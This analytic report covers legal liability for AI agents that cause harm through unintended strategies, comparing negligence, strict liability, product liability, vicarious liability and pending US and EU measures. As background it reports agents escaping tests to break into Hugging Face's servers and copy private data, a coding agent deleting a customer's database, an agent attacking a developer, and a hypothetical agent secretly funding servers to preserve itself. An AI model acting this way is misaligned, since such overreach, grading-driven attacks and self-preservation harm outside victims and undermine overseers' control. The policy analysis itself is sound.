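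Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on September 28 to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would apply before another accident, whereas a plaintiff can claim damages only after one.

The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The inquiry may address harm to Hugging Face's customers, whose data the agents accessed, better than harm to Hugging Face itself. The FTC also normally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted its power to recover money for victims.

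The White House has preferred commitments and warnings to new rules. On September 29, AI executives signed a document that makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely and calls for layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", which does not make it enforceable. The White House issued a warning on October 9. Neither the document nor the warning changes the hacking statute's requirements or gives an injured company a new legal claim.

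### The European Union's inquiry

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents after deciding that the documents the companies had published voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed the requests in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organizations based in the EU.

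On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October. The Act exempts research, as well as testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act did not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

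The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for trials that a company deliberately conducts outside the laboratory. A company that never meant its agents to leave the laboratory has a reasonable argument that it was not conducting such a trial, even though the agents reached Hugging Face's real servers. If that argument were accepted, companies that were worse at containing their tests would, oddly, benefit more from the exemption.

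The Commission's case against OpenAI looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, including risks from development. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, and its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI can reply that it was testing the model in a configuration that no customer could use.

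OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did in July 2026. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. That argument would not protect OpenAI if its risk assessment or incident reporting was still inadequate in August.

If the Act applies and the Commission opens proceedings, it can fine OpenAI or Anthropic for negligence alone, without proving that either company intended the attacks. Intent, which is so hard to establish under American hacking law, would affect at most the size of the fine.

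## Which liability rule should apply to agents that pursue unintended strategies

The European Commission could fine OpenAI for negligence without proving intent, and most of the liability rules proposed for AI agents do not require intent either. They differ mainly over whether a developer that took reasonable care must still pay when its agent hurts someone by pursuing an unintended strategy. The choice matters a lot in the United States. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to use legal liability to enforce AI safety, which could lead to conflicts over who pays.

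### A precaution that is worth its cost

Suppose a developer's agent has a 4 percent chance of causing strangers a $100 million loss through a strategy nobody chose. Better monitoring would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 1 percent. The expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $4 million to $1 million. Because the monitoring costs less than the $3 million of expected loss it avoids, a developer that skips it is negligent.

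If the developer pays for the monitoring and the loss happens anyway, a negligence claim fails because the developer took reasonable care. The victims then bear the whole $100 million loss, which has an expected cost of $1 million. Strict liability shifts that expected cost to the developer.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without monitoring | Developer's expected cost with monitoring | Expected loss left with victims if the developer picks the cheaper option |
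|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Negligence | $4 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $3 million | $0 |

Both negligence and strict liability make the monitoring worth buying, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to run the agent at all. Suppose the agent would earn the developer $2.5 million before these costs. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the monitoring and makes $500,000, so it runs the agent even though the monitoring and the remaining risk together cost $3 million. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the remaining risk and lose $500,000, so it doesn't run the agent.

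That is the better result if nobody else benefits from the agent. If its users gain another $1 million that the developer cannot charge them for, the agent is worth running, but strict liability prevents it. Much of the disagreement over strict liability is about how large such benefits are.

### Negligence under existing law

Courts can apply negligence to AI agents without waiting for a new statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified to the Senate in September 2026, praised judge-made law as "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations, Roll Call reported. The standard of care also rises as developers learn what can go wrong from incidents like those of 2026. An industry cannot lower that standard by neglecting a cheap precaution. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though radios were not standard in the industry.

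The missing precaution was easier to identify in the tugboat case, because anyone could see that the boats had no radios. Someone injured by an AI agent has to find the missing precaution in the developer's training, testing or monitoring, and show that it would have prevented the harm. The victim can demand internal records in a lawsuit, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack shows how much such records can reveal, but they won't include a precaution that nobody at the company considered.

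Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the more basic problem that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. In the example, that risk is the 1 percent that remains after the developer has done everything the law requires.

Defenders of negligence can answer that the law treats most accidents this way. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian usually owes nothing. That seems fair among drivers, because each exposes the others to a similar risk. It seems less fair to Hugging Face, which exposed OpenAI to no comparable risk and gained nothing from OpenAI's test.

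Several proposals in Congress would write a duty of care into federal law. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, other senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then find a missing precaution before anyone was hurt. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the same draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, it could override California's AB 316, which bars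 defendants from blaming the AI.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, addresses the problem of missing intent under the federal hacking law. Hawley said the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, gives somewhat different terms. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, so if the summary is accurate, the bill is stricter on developers than the word "reckless" suggests, and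 stricter on them than on operators.

OpenAI could not have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did it. A case under the bill would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the company had left its existing monitors off. The bill would close the gap in hacking law for careless developers, but a developer with reasonable safeguards would still not be liable.

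The criminal penalties are harder to defend than the civil ones. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but criminal law usually reserves prison for people who were at least aware of a danger. An executive who should have known that a model could hack but did not may only have been careless. Civil damages would compensate the victim without imprisoning anyone for carelessness.

### Product liability

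Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act, the main federal proposal for product liability. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, he argues that parents should be able to sue over harmful AI just as they can sue over a faulty toy car that hurts their child. The approach builds on the peanut jar cases and more recent ones like the Florida verdict against Tesla. It appeals because the victim can focus on the product instead of on who at the company knew what.

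Unlike a toy car that hurts a child because it breaks, an agent can hurt someone while everything in it is working, because a harmful strategy can be an effective way to do its task. A court would have to decide whether an agent that does this is defective.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced in the US Senate with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would partly settle the question. It defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that an unintended strategy was not part of the design. Unlike the EU's product liability directive, the bill also covers financial and reputational injury, so Scott Shambaugh could sue under it over the attack on him.

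To win on defective design, however, a plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the worked example, that alternative is the agent with better monitoring. Once the developer has bought the monitoring, the claim fails for the same reason a negligence claim does, and the victims bear the $1 million loss.

The bill contains three ways around this obstacle:

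- The victim does not need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out.
- A court may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and did not result solely from something else.
- A developer is strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it "exercised all possible care".

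The third could reach the remaining 1 percent, but the bill does not explain when an unintended strategy makes a product defective. The victim would say that an agent that breaks into strangers' computers is obviously defective. The developer would reply that one failure in a million tasks does not make an agent defective, any more than one wrong diagnosis makes a doctor incompetent. The victim's argument is better, because people expect a product never to do certain things, even in rare situations.

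Other parts of the bill would limit its use against AI agents. A design defect, or a defect that leads to strict liability, must exist at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI never sold the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The bill lets individuals and attorneys general sue but does not mention companies as plaintiffs, and it provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". Hugging Face and PocketOS would therefore probably get nothing, although the heading of the main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

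Under the bill, if the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer unless the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. So a deployer that carelessly left a password with broad access where its agent could find it would escape the federal claim. The victim might still sue it for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

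According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of their *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the deployer would be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This protects victims, but a small business could owe millions for a flaw it could not have found. The sponsors add that the law would apply to any suit filed after it passes, even over earlier harm, so people hurt in the 2026 incidents could use it. Developers could fairly object that they had no chance to insure against a rule that did not yet exist.

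Leake & Andersson trace part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group known for drafting business-friendly laws. The bill is therefore less radical than *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) suggests. That article, from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is tougher on developers. It is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. The bill covers only general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without human control. Developers of these models could not defend themselves by saying that a model acted autonomously, "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The bill would also void contracts that make customers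 indemnify the developer.

The Institute lists factors a court should consider in deciding whether a model is defective, including testing, security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. An override that is impractical to use would not protect the developer from liability. Uber's test car, for example, alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the crash, which left too little time to intervene. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could presume that missing records were unfavorable to the developer. These rules would make carelessness much easier to prove. But most of the listed factors concern whether the developer's practices were reasonable, so a careful developer might still avoid liability.

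### Treating the agent like an employee

If a hotel's clerk carelessly cancels a guest's room, the hotel is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. Supporters of vicarious liability would apply the same rule when the hotel replaces the clerk with an AI agent, because otherwise the hotel would reduce its liability by automating the job. The Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for Air Canada's chatbot, although it relied on the airline's own duty to its customer.

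Courts have treated a human employee's strategy as within the scope of the job even when the employer never chose it and would have rejected it. In 1862, an English court held a London bus company liable after its driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, which the company's written instructions had told him not to do. The company was liable because he was trying to win passengers for it and had only chosen a forbidden way to do his job.

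The modern American test is similar. An act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not mean to serve the employer in any way. An unintended strategy is by definition a way of pursuing the assigned goal, so it will usually fall within the scope. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a login problem in its assigned work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to complete their test, or to satisfy the grading they imagined. The attack on Shambaugh is less clear, but if it was meant to get the code accepted, it resembles the bus driver's conduct.

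The test works badly for an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Suppose a bookkeeping agent secretly spends its company's money on servers to keep a copy of itself running, and the copy damages another firm's systems. The company could argue that the agent's actions served none of the company's purposes, and so escape liability for the kind of behavior that worries people most.

Some courts use a broader test, under which employers can be liable for harm that is a characteristic risk of their activities. In 1968, an American appeals court held the government liable for a drunken Coast Guard sailor who opened the valves of a floating dry dock on his way back to his ship, partly sinking the dock. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew on a ship in the dock. A court could likewise treat the pursuit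 of unassigned goals as a characteristic risk of using learning agents.

An employer answers for legal wrongs its employees commit, but software cannot commit a legal wrong, so the same rule would leave a deployer with nothing to answer for. A court could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That test works for carelessness, since a human who deleted a live database on a guess would be negligent. For hacking or defamation, the court would also have to decide what the agent knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin would settle this with a presumption, and Gervais and Nay would use evidence of the agent's behavior.

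It is also unclear who the employer is. A business interviews its employees, trains them and can discipline them, but a deployer cannot retrain a model. A family that uses an agent to book holidays can supervise it even less than a business can. Employment law offers a partial solution. When a company hires out a crane and its operator to a builder, courts ask which of the two controlled the work that went wrong, and some hold both responsible. The developer resembles the crane company, and the deployer resembles the builder, who tells the operator what to lift.

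None of the main bills adopts vicarious liability. Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) borrows a different part of agency law, the duty of loyalty. It would require AI agents to protect users' data and act in the user's best interest, with a federal registry of trusted agents. This would help a traveler whose booking agent secretly favored one airline. It would do less for people other than the user, since an agent can be loyal to its user while attacking someone like Shambaugh.

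### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, which matters most when the developer knows far more than anyone else. In the example, suppose the developer's engineers think of a further check that costs $300,000 and would reduce the remaining risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The check avoids $500,000 of expected loss, so a strictly liable developer buys it to save a net $200,000. Under negligence, a developer has a financial reason to buy it only if a victim is likely to find out that the check was possible.

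Supporters build on the rule for dynamite, but agents resemble dynamite only partly. Courts reserve that rule for uncommon activities, while agents are becoming ordinary tools, and most of what they do is harmless. When agents that work online do cause harm, it is mostly financial, whereas explosives cause physical damage. A court could easily decline to extend the rule to agents, so the proposals rely on legislation.

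Those proposals are fairly narrow. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers only where a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. He also suggested letting consumers sue under the federal hacking law when an agent carries out an attack. The second proposal would matter more for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

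A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Deployers, universities and users would be exempt. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify the model, would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions.

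The $100 million loss in the example and the damage at Hugging Face would both fall far below the financial threshold. The cutoff for deaths is also odd, because families could collect without proving fault if a model's failure killed 100 people, but would have to rely on negligence or product liability if it killed 99. The Institute justifies the high threshold by arguing that no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb a catastrophe. That is a good reason to include catastrophes, but not to leave out a smaller loss that ruins one person.

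In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which is aimed at more ordinary cases, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Such a law would close the gap that Hawthorne describes only if it applied to developers that took reasonable care.

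Critics of strict liability usually object that it will slow down useful work. At the September hearing, most of the Republican senators emphasized the need to keep up with China. In the example, the rule adds $1 million to the costs of a careful developer that was already spending $2 million, and the developer could recover the increase by charging customers more. The burden would be much heavier for a small developer or one that gives its model away, because it has few customers to charge.

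A second objection is that deployers would become careless if developers always paid. PocketOS could have protected its database by storing a password properly, and Anthropic could not have done that for it. But strict liability can still account for the deployer's fault. A court could reduce what a careless deployer recovers for its own loss, and could let the developer recover from the deployer part of the damages it paid to a third party.

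### When the developer cannot pay

A developer cannot pay more than it has, which weakens every rule that relies on damages. Suppose the developer in the example has only $40 million. Under strict liability, skipping the monitoring now costs it 4 percent of $40 million, or $1.6 million on average. With the monitoring, it pays $2 million plus 1 percent of $40 million, or $2.4 million on average. It therefore saves $800,000 by skipping a precaution that is worth more than it costs. If an accident happened, the victims would not be compensated for at least $60 million of their $100 million in losses.

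Negligence can also fail to make an underfunded developer take care, but only when the developer has less money than it takes for strict liability to fail. Suppose the developer has $60 million. Without the monitoring, it expects to pay $2.4 million under either rule. With the monitoring, it expects to pay $2.6 million under strict liability but only $2 million under negligence, because a careful developer owes no damages under negligence. It therefore buys the monitoring under negligence but not under strict liability. Strict liability can thus produce less safety than negligence when a developer is moderately underfunded, unless something else guarantees that it can pay.

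Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that existing law may leave nobody liable, proposed two remedies in 2024. He would combine them with strict liability for harm caused by the most advanced AI systems.

Weil's first proposal is punitive damages for near misses. A near miss is a failure that causes limited harm the developer can pay for, but could easily have been a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. The court would add damages to reflect the disaster that did not happen. A jury must normally find something like malice or recklessness before it awards punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement.

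With $40 million in assets, the developer in the example would leave $60 million of a disaster unpaid. Suppose that small failures of the same kind happen ten times as often as the disaster, so their chance is 40 percent without monitoring and 10 percent with it. In one of them, an agent might break into a hospital's network and do $50,000 of damage before a technician disconnects it. If the court adds one-tenth of the unpaid $60 million, or $6 million, to the damages for each near miss, the developer faces these average costs (leaving out the small damages themselves):

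| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $0 | $2 million |
| Damages for the disaster, up to $40 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $4 million | $3 million |

These are the same totals as for a developer that could pay for everything, so the monitoring is worth buying again.

The calculation depends on how often near misses turn into disasters, and nobody has good figures for that. If the hospital's expert said one in ten and the developer's expert said one in ten thousand, a judge or jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Weil's supporters can reply that even a rough estimate is better than the present rule, which in effect sets the cost of a disaster too large for the developer to pay for at zero.

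American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be valid. The ratio in the example is 120 to 1. A statute that set out the calculation in advance might be more likely to be upheld than a jury's decision, because the Court was partly concerned that companies had no warning of the penalty.

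The most serious practical problem with Weil's rule may be that it would tempt developers to hide break-ins that the victims had not noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic published reports of their agents' escapes, and under the rule each report could have cost them a great deal of money. The rule would need a duty to report incidents, with a penalty for hiding one that is larger than the punitive damages a developer would owe after reporting it.

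Weil's second remedy is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous systems. In the example, an insurer that covers the full $100 million would charge at least $4 million without the monitoring and $1 million with it. The developer would save $3 million on its premium by spending $2 million on monitoring, however little money it had. The victims would also get paid. The incentive works only if the insurer can check that the monitoring is in place and knows roughly how much it reduces the risk.

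Insurers are already wary of AI agents, so they might charge far too much or refuse to sell coverage, and a refusal would in effect ban the agent. Supporters may see that as useful, because a developer that wanted coverage would have to produce evidence that its agent was safe. But no insurer could cover the largest disasters, so Weil combines insurance with punitive damages.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

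Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use those systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish how they built and tested a model and the instructions that govern its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures. They would lose the protection for reckless or willful misconduct. The bill does not cover self-driving cars.

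The proposal resembles a rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer usually satisfies its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient, decides whether the drug is suitable and remains liable for malpractice. A lawyer who reviews an AI system's draft contract is in a similar position. If the developer has disclosed that the system often gets tax clauses wrong, the lawyer can check them, and an injured client can still sue the lawyer.

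The similarity ends when nobody reviews each step. An agent may take hundreds of actions before a professional looks at the result, and its developer cannot disclose a strategy it has not discovered. If the agent attacks a stranger's computers, that stranger has never seen the disclosures and has no professional to sue for malpractice. The bill covers services to clients, so it probably would not apply to the stranger's claim anyway.

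A wider version that protected developers from liability to anyone would work badly in the worked example. If disclosure cost $100,000 and removed all liability, the developer would publish the documents, skip the monitoring and leave victims with the full $4 million of expected loss. The developer might lose its immunity on grounds of recklessness if the documents showed that it had knowingly taken a serious risk, but a 4 percent risk in a new technology may not be enough to prove recklessness.

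The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ordinary tort liability with immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. Audits would be an improvement. If an auditor had to confirm that the monitoring was in place before the developer got immunity, the developer would buy the monitoring, and victims would bear the same $1 million as under negligence. Developers would also know in advance what the law requires. But the auditor would have to keep up with agents that find new strategies, whereas a court judges a precaution after seeing what went wrong.

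Congress has paired legal immunity with compensation before. Since the 1980s, people injured by certain vaccines have been able to claim compensation from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and manufacturers have had strong protection from lawsuits. A similar fund for AI, which the RISE Act does not include, could pay the remaining $1 million without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

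### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for developers | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Announced at the end of September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against developers by outsiders | Discussion draft of October 7, 2026 |
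| RISE Act | Immunity in exchange for disclosure | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bills | Product liability, and strict liability for catastrophes | Templates with no legal force unless a legislature adopts them |

News reports disagree about whether Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Singapore published a discussion paper in May 2026, a step that comes well before legislation.

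### Customers and strangers

The best rule probably depends on whether the victim chose to use the agent. A business that deploys one can take its own precautions and decide whether the benefits justify the risk. Negligence, product liability and a fair contract seem adequate for the business's own losses. Strict liability would make the developer's other customers pay for that business's mistakes.

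Strangers can do almost none of this. Shambaugh could not have avoided the attack except by accepting bad code or giving up his role. For harm to people like him, strict liability for the developer seems the better rule, with the deployer sharing the cost if it was careless. The developer usually knows the most about what the agent might do, and it can spread the $1 million of remaining risk over everyone who benefits. This rule would need compulsory insurance, because otherwise developers without much money would have less reason to be careful than they do under negligence.

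The case for strict liability is weaker where the loss is purely financial and widely spread. If an agent takes down a payment network for an hour, thousands of shops lose sales, but many of those sales move to the next day or to a competitor. A developer that paid every shop in full would pay more than the economy lost. Courts already limit negligence claims for such losses partly for this reason, and a strict liability law would need a similar limit. The law could still cover direct victims of a break-in, such as Hugging Face, and people whose reputations an agent damages.

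The strongest argument against strict liability for harm to strangers is that agents may bring large benefits that their developers cannot charge for, such as a medical discovery that other companies copy. A legislature could deal with this by subsidizing that research directly. Leaving accident victims to bear their own losses also subsidizes developers, but the victims have not agreed to it, and the subsidy is larger for developers whose agents are more dangerous.
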